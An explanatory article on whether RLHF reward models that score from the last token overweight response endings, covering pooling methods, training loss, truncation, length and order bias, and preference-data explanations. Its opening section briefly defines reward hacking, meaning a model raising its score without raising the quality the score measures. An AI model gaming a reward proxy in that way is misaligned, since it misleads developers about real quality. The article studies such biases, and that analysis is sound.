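# Do Reward Models Overweight the End of a Response? Pooling, Style and Truncation

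## How a reward model turns a response into one number

A reward model is a language model that developers have retrained to grade text instead of writing it. It takes a prompt and a complete response and returns one number, and a higher number should mean that people would prefer the response. Because human judgement is slow and expensive, developers collect a limited set of comparisons, in which people (or another language model in their place) pick the better of two responses. They fit the reward model to those choices, then use it to grade the far larger number of responses produced when they train or run a chatbot. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the reward model as a proxy for the real objective, and a proxy is open to reward hacking, which means raising the score without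 raising the quality it should measure.

A reward model usually computes its score from its internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word), although a response may run to thousands of tokens and the model builds up a state at every one. This design could make the score depend too much on how a response ends, but it may not, since the last state can carry information about everything before it. A preference for certain endings could just as well come from the people who made the comparisons.

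### From text to a score

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks for the first ten Fibonacci numbers. The response is 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 13, 21, 34, but the seventh number should be 8.

Software first splits the prompt and the response into tokens and joins them into one sequence. The sequence normally ends with an end-of-sequence (EOS) token, the marker that a model emits when it has finished. Each token then gets a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and a decoder-only transformer (the type of network behind most chatbots) revises those vectors layer by layer. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, an open reward model that *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) analyzes, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. A token's vector after the last layer is its hidden state.

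In each layer, an attention step mixes a weighted combination of information from other tokens' vectors into the current one, and a feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately. Decoder-only models apply a causal mask to attention, which *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024) writes as α_ij = 0 for j > i, meaning that token i places zero weight on any later token j. These models learn by predicting the next token, and without the mask they could copy it from the input.

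In the Fibonacci response, the state at the 5 is the same whether an 8 or a 10 comes next. The state at the 10 can reflect the mistake, and so can the states at 13, 21 and 34. Only the state at the end can draw on the whole response.

To get a score, developers remove the part of the language model that predicts the next token and put a linear head in its place:

r = w · h_T + b

Here h_T is the hidden state at the last token T, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The head multiplies each number in h_T by its weight, adds up the products and adds b. Most open-source code works this way. Hugging Face's *LLaMA* documentation, for instance, describes a class that puts a linear layer on top of the model and applies it to the last token. Software processes responses in batches and pads the shorter ones, so the class must find the last token that isn't padding.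 This is usually the EOS token, but a response cut off by a length limit has none.

The common defence of this design is based on the mask. *You Only Judge Once* (2026), which presents a reward model that scores several responses in one pass, argues that the last token "naturally aggregates information from the entire response" and so needs no further summarising. Nadaf writes the final state, h_T, as the last token's starting vector plus everything the attention and feed-forward steps added to it, so the score is also a sum, with one term per step. Feed-forward steps work within a single position, so anything in the score that concerns the seventh Fibonacci number must have reached the last position through attention, either directly or via the tokens in between.

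Although this sum correctly describes how the score is calculated, it is a poor guide to which parts of the network influence the score. In the Skywork model, Nadaf compared the size of each part's term with the effect of swapping that part's output for the one from the competing response, and found an average rank correlation of about −0.26. A more direct way to find out how much an early mistake counts is to change the text and see how the score changes.

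### What the training loss touches

Each item of preference data holds a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, turns the two scores into a probability that the preferred response wins:

P = σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

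L = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

Suppose the preferred response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0. The difference is 1, the implied probability is about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be about 0.27 and the loss about 1.31. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which raises the preferred response's score relative to the rejected one's. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the score difference is one minus the probability, so it is about 0.73 when the model ranks the pair wrongly and 0.27 when it ranks the pair correctly.

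Only the gap between the two scores matters. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 give the same 0.73, so the scale has no natural zero, and b cancels out of the loss. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a detailed reproduction of an early project on summarising posts, sets b after training so that the reference summaries in the dataset score zero on average.

Both scores in the loss come from the last token. The head could produce a number at any other position, since all the hidden states have the same length, but standard training doesn't use those numbers. *The N+ Implementation Details* prints them for one short summary, scored by a reward model of about a billion parameters. The output is −4.87 at the first token, −7.04 at the fifth, −1.83 at the last word, 0.24 at the closing question mark and 0.65 at the EOS token. Only the 0.65 serves as the reward. Training never gave the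 earlier numbers a meaning, so they don't show that the summary was bad until its last two tokens.

Nikulkov tested how well a reward model's outputs at earlier tokens rank responses. A standard reward model built on Qwen3 8B, an open language model, ranked 90.3% of test pairs correctly from the final token, but only 52.0% when it had just the first half of each response, barely better than chance. One built on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 92.6% to 51.1%. The two largest models each reached 60.1% at the halfway point. Some of this shortfall is unavoidable, because the second half of a response often contains what decides the comparison. But most of it is avoidable, at least in large models. When Nikulkov added terms to the loss that also train the outputs at earlier tokens, the largest model's halfway accuracy rose to 88.9% with the same architecture and data.

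Training still shapes the states at earlier tokens, because gradients from h_T flow back to them through attention. The model can therefore learn to store useful information in those states and carry it forward. However, the loss doesn't directly penalize a bad output partway through the response.

### Where the score goes

The simplest use of the score is best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Rejection sampling then trains the language model on the selected responses, typically with 10 to 30 or more candidates per prompt, according to Lambert. Both methods use only the ranking, so when several good candidates have similar scores, a quirk that shifts one score by a tenth of a point can decide which candidate is selected.

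In reinforcement learning, the language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes the tokens in high-scoring responses more likely. Early RLHF work mostly used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues explain in *Back to Basics* (2024) that under PPO, only the EOS token gets the reward model's score, while every other token gets just a penalty for deviating from the original model. They argue for treating the whole response as a single action instead. Lambert describes similar algorithms that give every token in a response the same credit.

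Crediting the score at the end of a response mostly doesn't favour endings, because RLHF normally runs without discounting. The reward therefore counts in full towards the return from every token, including the first. Which parts of the response raise or lower the reward depends on the reward model, not on when PPO assigns it.

### Other ways to pool

Unless it scores every step separately, as process reward models do for chains of reasoning, a reward model has to turn many hidden states into one vector z before the head can score it. The rule for doing so is called pooling. Miao, Liang and Du (2026), in *AdaJudge*, compare the main options. For a response of T tokens they come to this:

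- Last-token pooling: z = h_T
- Mean pooling: z = (1/T) Σ_t h_t
- Attention pooling: z = Σ_t β_t h_t, with β_t = exp(a · h_t + c) / Σ_s exp(a · h_s + c)

In the last formula a and c are learned, and the weights β_t are positive and add up to one. This is a single extra step on top of the transformer, separate from the attention inside its layers. With all the weight on the final token, it reduces to last-token pooling, and with equal weights it reduces to mean pooling. (Miao and colleagues let their attention pooling range over the prompt as well, and they score z with a small network where most reward models have a linear head.)

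With a linear head, mean pooling is equivalent to scoring every token and averaging the scores. Every state has equal weight, but the causal mask lets early tokens affect more states than late ones. In a response of 400 tokens, a mistake at token 100 can alter 301 of the states in the average, while a mistake in the final four tokens can alter only four, or 1%. The mask therefore tilts mean pooling towards the beginning of the response, though the actual effect also depends on how far each state moves. *Causal2Vec* (2025), a paper on text embeddings (vectors that represent whole texts, used in search for example), similarly notes that early states contain nothing about what follows, which skews the average.

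Some designs use both the final state and an average. The reward predictor in *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) receives the state at the token that ends the assistant's turn, joined to the mean state over the answer's tokens.

### Ending sensitivity, order bias and length bias

Ending sensitivity is how much more the score changes when a given change comes near the end of a response than when it comes earlier. In the Fibonacci case, one could replace the 8 in seventh place with 10, or the 34 in tenth place with 36, so that both errors are off by two, and compare the drops in score. If the early error lowered the score by half a point and the late one by a point and a half, the model would be sensitive to endings for this kind of error.

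Papers on language models as judges often report a "position bias", by which they usually mean a preference for an option because of its place in a list or pair. This order bias is different from overweighting the end of a response. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) gave four language models pairs of summaries in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order flipped the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), changing only the order moved the score of RRM-7B, a pairwise reward model, between 75.8 and 29.6 on a test of instruction following.

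These systems take in several candidates at once. Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, point out that each candidate's score in a shared prompt depends on the whole prompt, whereas a model that scores one candidate at a time cannot have this order effect. The ordinary sequence-level reward model scores one candidate at a time, so figures like the 53% are not evidence about how it treats the end of a response. Order within the text can still affect the score. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that the order of answers affected reward models' scores in both free-form text and multiple-choice questions.

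*BiasReducer* (2026) defines length bias as a preference for longer or shorter responses regardless of their quality. Fein and colleagues tested for it with school maths problems, each with a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer (171 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. None of the five reward models did. An older one favoured the padded answers, while several newer ones penalised them, sometimes so heavily that a concise wrong answer scored higher than a padded correct one.

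Changes in length make ending sensitivity hard to measure. Adding a friendly closing sentence changes the ending but also lengthens the response, and cutting the response off shortens it as well as stopping it mid-thought. Swapping a passage for another of the same length avoids this problem, so the Fibonacci comparison above replaces numbers instead of deleting them.

Papers differ on whether last-token pooling itself favours endings. *Causal2Vec* assumes that it brings a "recency bias" to text embeddings. Miao and colleagues expect much the same in reward models, where last-token pooling should catch a wrong conclusion but often miss an earlier flaw. *You Only Judge Once* treats the last state as a fair summary of the whole text. The causal mask doesn't settle the disagreement, because it only limits what the last state can contain, and what that state does contain depends on training.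 If the people who compared the responses judged mainly by the conclusion, a reward model could learn to do the same with any pooling method.

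## The case that reading only the last token overweights endings

With last-token pooling, one vector of fixed size has to hold everything in a response that matters to the score, whether the response is ten tokens long or ten thousand. Miao and colleagues think small models in particular lack the capacity to fit every kind of evidence into it, for example both a wrong answer in the last line and an unsafe suggestion spread over several paragraphs. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, a 2025 review, describes a related problem called over-squashing, the loss of detail when information from many tokens passes into one vector. The last token takes in the most positions and so loses the most detail, but the model scores the response from that token's state alone.

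Nikulkov objects that a standard reward model's outputs become meaningful only near the EOS token, because the loss ignores the outputs at earlier tokens. Nikulkov doesn't claim that this makes endings count for more, but if the model does most of its assessing in the last few positions, the text just before them may well have more influence on the score.

Training might not correct such an imbalance. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) points out that information from a distant token weakens on its way to the final position, and so does the gradient that would teach the final position to use that token. A token with little influence at the start of training therefore gets only a weak push to gain more.

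This is a reasonable worry, but the last state doesn't have to store the whole response. It only has to hold what matters for the score. In the Fibonacci example, the state at the wrong 10 can already register the mistake, and the last position then only needs to pick up a signal that something went wrong. Also, when Nikulkov did train the outputs at earlier tokens, accuracy at the final token barely changed, so the missing training doesn't seem to cost much overall. (Overall accuracy could still hide a difference between early and late errors.)

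### Counting the routes to the score

This example uses a 1,000-token response (T = 1,000) and ignores the prompt for now. Each layer adds its output to the vector it received (a residual connection), so under last-token pooling the final token's starting vector has a direct route to the score. The 999 earlier tokens can affect the score only through attention.

Mean pooling instead favors earlier tokens, because token t can affect T − t + 1 of the averaged states. The final token can affect only its own state, which has a weight of 1/1,000 when T = 1,000.

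*Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves an upper limit on how strongly each input token can affect the final state. The limit is a sum over all the paths a token's information could take to the last position, where at each layer the information can stay in place or move to a later position. In a 1,000-token input, the last token has only one path, while the first has 1,000 through a two-layer network and roughly 10^59 through a 32-layer network. Most of these paths carry almost no information, so the higher count does not show that early tokens dominate under last-token pooling.

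Chowdhury works out how much they carry in a network that has not yet been trained, where each position gives equal attention to itself and to every token before it. Let M be the matrix of these attention weights, with M_ij = 1/i for j ≤ i and 0 otherwise. In this simplified model, a layer with a residual connection is

N = (1 − α)I + αM

where I is the identity matrix (each token keeps its own vector) and α is the share that comes from attention. After H layers, the last row of N^H gives each token's share of the influence on the final state. For mean pooling, one averages all the rows instead. With two layers and α = 1/2, the shares are as follows:

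| Token | States it can affect | Share, last-token pooling | Share, mean pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.24% | 1.12% |
| 500 | 501 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| 999 | 2 | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 25.05% | 0.03% |

Last-token pooling gives an enormous advantage to the final token only. In a 1,000-token sequence, token 999 has less influence than token 1.

Real networks show the same general pattern of influence before training. Chowdhury measured how strongly each input position affects the final state in an untrained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model with 24 layers. Influence was high at the beginning, low in the middle and very high at the last token, and its rank correlation with the theory's predictions was 0.99.

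The argument so far is structural. It describes which connections exist and how strong they are before training, but doesn't measure how far a trained reward model's score moves when someone changes a word. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general theorem with the same limitation. The theorem caps the effect of token i at a multiple of A_T,i under last-token pooling and at the same multiple of (1/T) Σ_j A_j,i under mean pooling, where A describes the combined flow through all layers. A trained model's actual sensitivity may be well below these caps.

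### The last token is usually the same

A serious objection to the direct-route argument is that the last token of a finished response is normally the EOS token or another fixed marker from the chat template, so its starting vector is the same for an excellent response and a terrible one. That vector adds the same amount to both scores and, like the constant b, cancels when the Bradley-Terry loss takes the difference. The 25% in the table therefore can't separate two finished responses. The cancellation isn't perfect in many models, because they rescale the final state before it reaches the head.

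Without it, the pattern reverses. The first of the remaining 999 tokens has the most influence and the last has the least. In practice the prompt comes before the response, so the two places with the most built-in influence, the start and the end of the sequence, both hold text that the responses share. If a reward model overweights the endings of finished responses, it must be because the last state attends more to the final sentences than to earlier ones.

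The EOS state can also behave very differently from the state at the last word. *Scaling Multilingual Semantic Search in Uber Eats Delivery* (2026) compares ways of making embeddings for a search engine. Reading the EOS state put a correct result first for 18.1% of queries, compared with 3.0% for the last word's state and 2.1% for the average of all states. The paper attributes this to the EOS token having become a learned summary point, while the last word's state was tied to whatever field or punctuation mark came last. Intuitions about the last word of a text may therefore not apply to the EOS token that follows it.

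### Whether attention favours recent text

We can expect a pretrained model's attention to favour recent text, since nearby words are usually the most useful for predicting the next one. Barbero and colleagues suggest that models learn a recency bias for this reason. Position encodings can add to it. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that, without residual connections, causal masking shifts influence towards the first token as layers accumulate. They also showed that common position encodings partly offset this shift by weakening attention to distant tokens.

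Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, added residual connections to this theory and compared it with ten pretrained models of 3 to 176 billion parameters. They measured how much a small change to each input token's vector altered the probability of the predicted next word. On texts of 256 tokens, early and recent tokens often had more influence than those in the middle. Adding residual connections cut the average mismatch between the theory and the measurements from 0.62 to 0.09, on a scale where 1 means all the predicted influence is at the wrong end of the text.

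Chowdhury's results after pretraining are probably the best support for the view. The spike at the end covered only the last token in the untrained Qwen2 model, but the final 10–15% of the text in the pretrained version. In a 1,000-token response, that would be the last 100 to 150 tokens, or about a closing paragraph. A reward model starts from a pretrained model, so it could inherit this pattern, and here the affected text does differ between responses.

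However, these experiments measured influence on the next word, for which recent text does matter more. A reward model's last state is used to score the response instead, and further training can change what it attends to. Even in ordinary language models, late tokens don't always have more influence. Barbero and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 a long string of ones ending in a zero and asked for the last digit. By about 300 digits it was starting to answer "one", and it did better when the zero came first. The test is artificial, but it shows that many similar tokens can obscure a detail near the end.

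### What text embeddings show

Many text-embedding models also read the final state of a decoder-only transformer, and the claim that this favors the end of the text is common in that field. *NV-Embed* (2024) warns that embeddings taken from the EOS token "may suffer from recency bias", and *Causal2Vec* tries to counter the bias by adding a special token that carries a summary of the text and joining its state to the EOS state.

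However, researchers who measured position bias in finished embedding models mostly found that the models overweight beginnings. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) compared the embedding of a whole text with embeddings of its beginning, middle and end. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the similarity on one dataset was 0.87 for the beginning, 0.75 for the middle and 0.73 for the end.

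Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PosIR*, tested ten embedding models on 310 datasets in ten languages. They located the exact passage that answers each query and compared documents of similar length, so that effects of length wouldn't be mistaken for effects of position. Most models did best when the passage came early. NV-Embed-v2 favoured the end, which is surprising because the NV-Embed design doesn't use last-token pooling. It passes all the token states through an extra attention layer and averages the result. Qwen3-Embedding does read the last token but favours the beginning, the reverse of what the pooling argument would lead one to expect.

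Yu, Han and Park (2026) ran the most direct test in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?* They tested eight pretrained models, including four decoder-only models with last-token pooling. Before any training for search, the decoder-only models were biased towards the end of a text, as the view predicts. The other four, which read text in both directions, were slightly biased towards the beginning.

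Yu and colleagues then trained each model in four ways on about 41,000 examples made from Wikipedia articles. In three of them, every answer was in the same third of the article (first, middle or last), and in the fourth the answers were spread evenly. In all eight models, search worked best near the position emphasised in training. For BLOOM-560M, one of the models with last-token pooling, the score at the worst position was 54% below the score at the best after training on early answers, 43% below after training on late answers, and 8% below after balanced training.

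Last-token pooling may initially favour endings, but a modest amount of training can remove or even reverse that bias. Miao and colleagues trained their reward models on a similar number of preference pairs, about 40,500. Searching for facts differs from judging quality, and Yu and colleagues' models kept some of their original tendencies. Still, this experiment makes it hard to argue that reading the last token forces a model to favour endings.

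### What different kinds of pooling can express

A weaker claim is that the last state is a poor summary of a text, wherever the important part is. Whether this is true also depends on training. Ding and colleagues tested Mistral-7B without training it to produce embeddings. On SciFact, a test of finding evidence for scientific claims, mean pooling scored 42.1 and last-token pooling 0.35. With a trained embedding model, *M3DR* (2025) found the opposite order on a document-search benchmark, where last-token pooling scored 49.3 and mean pooling 35.9. The last state seems to become a good summary when developers train it to be one, as they do when they build a reward model.

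Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues (2025), in *Pool Me Wisely*, offer the most general theory of the choice. They consider two inputs that differ by at most ε and ask how likely it is that the pooled vectors differ by more than σ. For an input of n tokens, they prove that this probability is at most

- Last-token pooling: C · ε/σ
- Mean pooling: C · ε/(σ√n)

where C is the same in both cases and depends on the network and the length of the input. With 1,000 tokens, the limit for last-token pooling is about 32 times higher. Averaging smooths out small differences between inputs, whereas the last state can preserve them. That could help a reward model notice a single wrong digit, but it could also make the score jump when someone rewords a sentence.

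The theorem can't show whether endings get too much weight, because its formula includes the total change to the input, ε, but not where the change was made. The proof also covers only a single layer with a special form of normalisation, although Ennadir and colleagues argue that it extends to deeper networks. The theorem gives only upper limits, so a model with last-token pooling may be much less sensitive than its limit.

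Their experiments are more informative about position. With Llama3-8B, the right next word was among the top ten guesses 90.6% of the time with last-token pooling, compared with 56.0% for mean pooling. But on Banking, a text-classification test, the same model scored 45.1% with last-token pooling and 87.6% with mean pooling.

Ennadir and colleagues also let a model learn how much weight to give each position. With Mistral-7B, the weights concentrated on the final token for next-word prediction but were nearly uniform for text classification. Scoring a response is arguably closer to classification, so this result suggests that earlier states contain useful evidence and that a reward model that reads only the last state could miss some of it. The result does not suggest that the missed evidence comes mainly from the beginning of the response.

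### What the view predicts

If last-token pooling does overweight endings, reward models that use it should catch late errors more often than equally serious early ones in responses of the same length. Comparing a wrong final answer with a slip in an aside wouldn't test this, because a careful human reader would also mind the wrong answer more. Miao and colleagues' benchmarks can't test the prediction either, because they sort response pairs by subject and difficulty, not by where the flaw is.

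Other kinds of pooling should also reduce the gap between late and early errors if the pretrained model and preference data stay the same. Mean pooling might even reverse it, because an early token can affect many more states than a late one. If the gap stays the same whichever states the head reads, pooling probably isn't the cause. Higher overall accuracy wouldn't confirm the prediction, because a different pooling rule could help equally with errors throughout the response.

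Finally, a missing EOS token should disrupt the score. The head learned to read the state at the EOS token, but when a length limit cuts a response off, it reads the state at an ordinary word instead. The last token's direct effect on the score cancels out when every response ends in EOS, but not when the last word varies from response to response. This would happen even in a reward model that weighs every part of a finished response fairly, so a large change in score after truncation wouldn't by itself show that the model overweights endings.

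## The case that the cause lies in the preference data, or that endings deserve the weight

A reward model could also overweight endings because the responses in its training pairs differed mainly in how they ended, regardless of which hidden states its reward head uses. Or the extra weight may be correct, since the end of a response often contains the answer the reader wanted.

### What a preference pair teaches

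Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out what one training step does to a reward model if only the head changes and the hidden states stay fixed. Let h₊ and h₋ be the final states of the preferred and the rejected response, and let P be the model's current probability that the preferred one wins. With learning rate η, the step changes the score of any other response, with final state h, by

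Δr = η (1 − P) h · (h₊ − h₋)

Whatever the two final states have in common cancels, so the head learns only from their difference. The same formula holds for the averaged vectors under mean pooling, so this does not depend on h being the state at the last token.

Suppose one entry in the pooled vector is 1 when the conclusion is sound and another is 1 when the argument is sound. Suppose also that, of 100 training pairs, 80 differ only in the conclusion and 20 only in the argument. If the head starts at zero, its first gradient step over all the pairs gives the conclusion four times the weight of the argument. Longer training narrows the ratio, because the model soon ranks the 80 pairs well and learns less from them. A reward model like this would be sensitive to endings because of its data.

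The formula also shows how pooling could still matter. If an early flaw barely changes the last hidden state, then h₊ − h₋ is close to zero for every pair that differs only in that flaw, and the head can't learn from those pairs however many there are. In practice, the hidden states also change during training, so the model may learn to carry information about the flaw through to the last state.

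Real preference data contain strong regularities that a model can learn. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, analysed seven preference datasets with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal vectors into features that people can name. A few features accounted for most of what could be predicted about the choices. Movva and colleagues also found that preferences differ between datasets. Reddit users prefer informality and jokes, while the annotators behind HH-RLHF and PRISM, two collections of rated chatbot conversations, mark them down.

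*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) separates the causal attributes of a response, such as factual accuracy and relevance, from spurious ones, such as length and formatting, which only correlate with preference in a particular dataset. Standard training can make a reward model very sensitive to both. A good ending could be causal if readers need it, or spurious if it just happens to appear in better responses.

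### Reward models trained only on beginnings

The main evidence for the data explanation comes from *Shallow Preference Signals* by Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025). They cut every response in three public preference datasets to its first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25%, and trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model on each version, starting from gemma-2b-it, a small open language model. They tested the models on RewardBench, a standard set of response pairs with known winners. To check whether the results depended on machine-written text, they repeated the experiment with SHP, a dataset of human responses and human preferences. The table gives accuracy in percent.

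| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.85 | 75.88 | 76.35 | 70.00 | 69.92 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.91 | 73.27 | 71.94 | 70.18 | 63.55 |
| RLHFlow | 65.96 | 72.16 | 69.71 | 62.44 | 55.62 |
| SHP | 70.08 | 70.56 | 69.89 | 68.82 | 67.12 |

Throwing away the second half of every response barely hurt performance, and with the RLHFlow data it improved performance by six points. If the difference between preferred and rejected responses lay mostly in their endings, these models should have done much worse. Much of what a reward model can learn from these datasets must therefore be in the first half of the responses.

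Even very short openings contain some of the preference signal. Qi and colleagues also trained separate models for the four qualities that UltraFeedback rates (helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness). Average accuracy was 88% with full responses, 79.5% with the first fifth and 70.5% with the first tenth. Guessing would give 50%.

The overall scores obscure large changes within categories, though. With the Skywork data, training on only the first 40% of each response lowered accuracy on RewardBench's chat questions from 80.7% to 70.4% and raised accuracy on its reasoning questions from 70.4% to 81.0%. The whole RLHFlow gain came from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 59.8% to 83.7% with the first half of each response but was only 57.2% with the first quarter. Swings this big suggest that the result of a single training run is noisy. The small Skywork gain also disappears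 in a plain average of the four RewardBench categories, where the model trained on full responses scores 75.9% and the one trained on the first 40% scores 75.2%.

The jump in reasoning accuracy could even support the view that reward models overweight endings. Qi and colleagues think that truncation removes noise. If so, something in the second halves of the RLHFlow responses made the full-response model less accurate, possibly by training it to give endings too much weight. The experiment doesn't identify what the model learned from those second halves.

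### Why an early signal doesn't rule out a late bias

Qi and colleagues show what a model can learn from the beginnings of responses, but not which part it relies on when it trains on whole responses. A response that opens with the right answer often repeats it at the end, and a clear writer is usually clear throughout. When the beginning and end contain the same information, a model can reach the same accuracy by relying on either.

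For the models trained on truncated text, the last token came from the middle of the original response. The accuracy figures don't rule out that the words just before the cut still had the most influence on the score.

Length is a further complication because Qi and colleagues kept a fixed percentage of each response. A 400-token response paired with a 200-token one became 200 tokens against 100, so it was still twice as long. If annotators tended to pick the longer response, a reward model could still learn that preference from the first halves, even though length is a property of the whole text and has little to do with openings.

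Scoring partial responses with already-trained reward models gives mixed results. *InCo-DPO* (2025) used ArmoRM, an open reward model, to score the first 100 tokens and the full text of responses by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The correlation was 0.81, but this is inflated because some responses were shorter than 100 tokens, so their two scores were identical. *TreeBoN* (2024) used a different reward model, cut responses after a third of their length and found "barely any correlation". It attributes this to the reward model having trained only on complete sequences. Nikulkov's largest model became much more accurate at earlier tokens once training covered them, so the low correlation is probably due more to the model's untrained output at those tokens than to a lack of information in the partial response.

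Separate evidence comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without building a reward model first. In *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) compared three open models before and after DPO and found that their next-token probabilities changed most at the start of a response. They then multiplied each token's contribution to the loss by γ^t, where t is the token's position and γ is slightly below 1, so that later tokens counted for less. This raised scores on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark, by 5.9 to 8.8 points. Qi and colleagues found that DPO on the first halves of the Skywork responses worked about as well as DPO on the full responses (length-controlled win rates of 25.2% for halves and 24.9% for full responses), but the benefit disappeared when they used only the first quarter.

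These results are weaker evidence about reward models than they look. When a model writes text, its first few words determine its approach to the rest, so changes to its behaviour show up early. A reward model reads an existing response, so this reasoning doesn't apply to it. Shao and colleagues also say that their weighting reduces DPO's bias towards long responses, which could account for some of the gain.

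Huang, He and colleagues (2026) offer a different guess about the data in *Long-form RewardBench*. They suggest that training pairs often differ mostly in the latter part of the text, because the first part is the prompt, which both responses share. That explains why a model might pay more attention to the response than to the prompt, but not why it would give more weight to the end of the response than to its beginning. Their suggestion also seems hard to reconcile with the results of Qi and colleagues.

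### The same data with a different readout

If the data settled everything, two models with the same training pairs should learn the same preferences however they compute the score. Razin and colleagues tested this by comparing an ordinary reward model, with a linear head on the final state, with an implicit reward model, which has no head. Its score comes from the probabilities that the language model gives to the response:

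r = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π is the model in training, π_ref is a copy from before training, and β is a constant. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so this score is a sum with one term per token. The two kinds of model had the same starting point, data and Bradley-Terry loss.

In the simplest experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the preferred responses all expressed agreement, for example "A truthful reply is yes". Reward models with a head and implicit reward models both ranked every pair of original responses correctly. Razin and colleagues then reworded the responses, using "certainly" or "absolutely" for agreement and "nope" or "not really" for disagreement. The models with a head still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit ones ranked only about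 2% correctly, far worse than guessing.

Raising the probability of "yes" lowers the probability of other words that would fit in the same place, including synonyms such as "certainly". A head on the hidden state avoids this problem as long as the two words lead to similar states.

The gap was smaller in a more realistic test, with six language models and 2,000 training pairs from UltraFeedback. The ordinary reward models ranked 75.2% of new pairs correctly, compared with 64.6% for the implicit ones. After paraphrasing or translation, the figures fell to 66.5% and 60.2%. But on maths and code the implicit models did better, at 72.0% against 62.1%.

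The readout therefore affects what a model learns from a given set of pairs, so the data can't fully explain a reward model's biases. But this doesn't help the case against last-token pooling much, because the model that read only the last state relied less on surface wording. Razin and colleagues also trained a version whose head read the average of all the response's states, and its results followed the same pattern as the last-state version's. They add that the states at earlier tokens might mislead when the last token can completely change what a response means. None of these tests moved a flaw from one part of a response to another, so they don't directly measure ending sensitivity.

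### When an ending should count for more

The other defence of reward models is that they may give endings extra weight but are often right to do so. It relies on the argument in *You Only Judge Once* that the last state can draw on the whole response. If so, a model that gives more weight to the conclusion can still use the rest of the response, and has learned that the conclusion matters more.

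The end of a response often deserves extra weight. Someone who asks for a medicine dose will act on the number at the end, and correct working won't help if that number is wrong. The end can also change the meaning of what came before it. In Nikulkov's example, the correct answer "Rome" becomes wrong when the response continues with "GA", because Rome, GA is a city in the US state of Georgia. An early mistake can also matter less than one in the last sentence, because the response can still correct it.

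Nikulkov's account of what a reward model should output partway through a response makes this more precise. Ideally, the output after token k would be the expected final reward given the text so far:

V_k = E[R | x, y_0, …, y_k]

The effect of token k is then d_k = V_k − V_(k−1), and these effects add up to the final score if an empty response scores zero. Suppose a solution to a maths problem earns 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and that just before the answer there is a 60% chance that it will be right. The answer moves the expected score up by 0.4 or down by 0.6. If an essay misreads the question in its first sentence, most of the drop in expected score should come there.

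Even a perfect reward model's score could therefore change a lot near the end of a response, because the response's quality may have been uncertain until then. Ending sensitivity is different because it compares final scores.

### Moving the same flaw

One can test whether ending sensitivity is warranted by moving a flaw to another place where it is equally serious and checking whether the penalty changes. This works best with responses whose parts can come in any order. Suppose a user asks for ten countries and their capitals, and the response includes "Australia: Sydney" (the capital is Canberra). One version lists this item second and another lists it ninth, with the other nine items correct and in the same order. Both versions have the same words and the same single error, so a user has no reason to prefer either.

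Each version also needs a sound counterpart, with "Canberra" in the same place, in case the reward model happens to like one order of countries better. (Huang and colleagues use a similar control in their tests with inserted errors.) The ending sensitivity is then

(s_late − r_late) − (s_early − r_early)

where r is the score with the error and s is the score of the sound counterpart. If the early error lowers the score from 3.0 to 2.4 and the late one lowers it from 2.9 to 1.7, the penalties are 0.6 and 1.2, and the difference is 0.6. One list proves little, so the test would need many lists, kinds of error and positions. Reward models also use different scales, which makes raw differences hard to compare. Razin and colleagues deal with this problem by dividing gaps between scores by the standard deviation of the model's scores on the test set, and the same would work here.

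The parts of many responses aren't interchangeable. In a proof, an early error can undermine every later step, and in a recipe, a wrong oven temperature matters wherever it appears. For such texts, careful readers would have to judge how serious the flaw is in each position. The model's sensitivity to endings would be unwarranted only to the extent that it exceeds theirs. It would be best to point out the errors to these readers, because those who skim the middle of a long response would otherwise miss errors there, and the model would be judged against their inattention.

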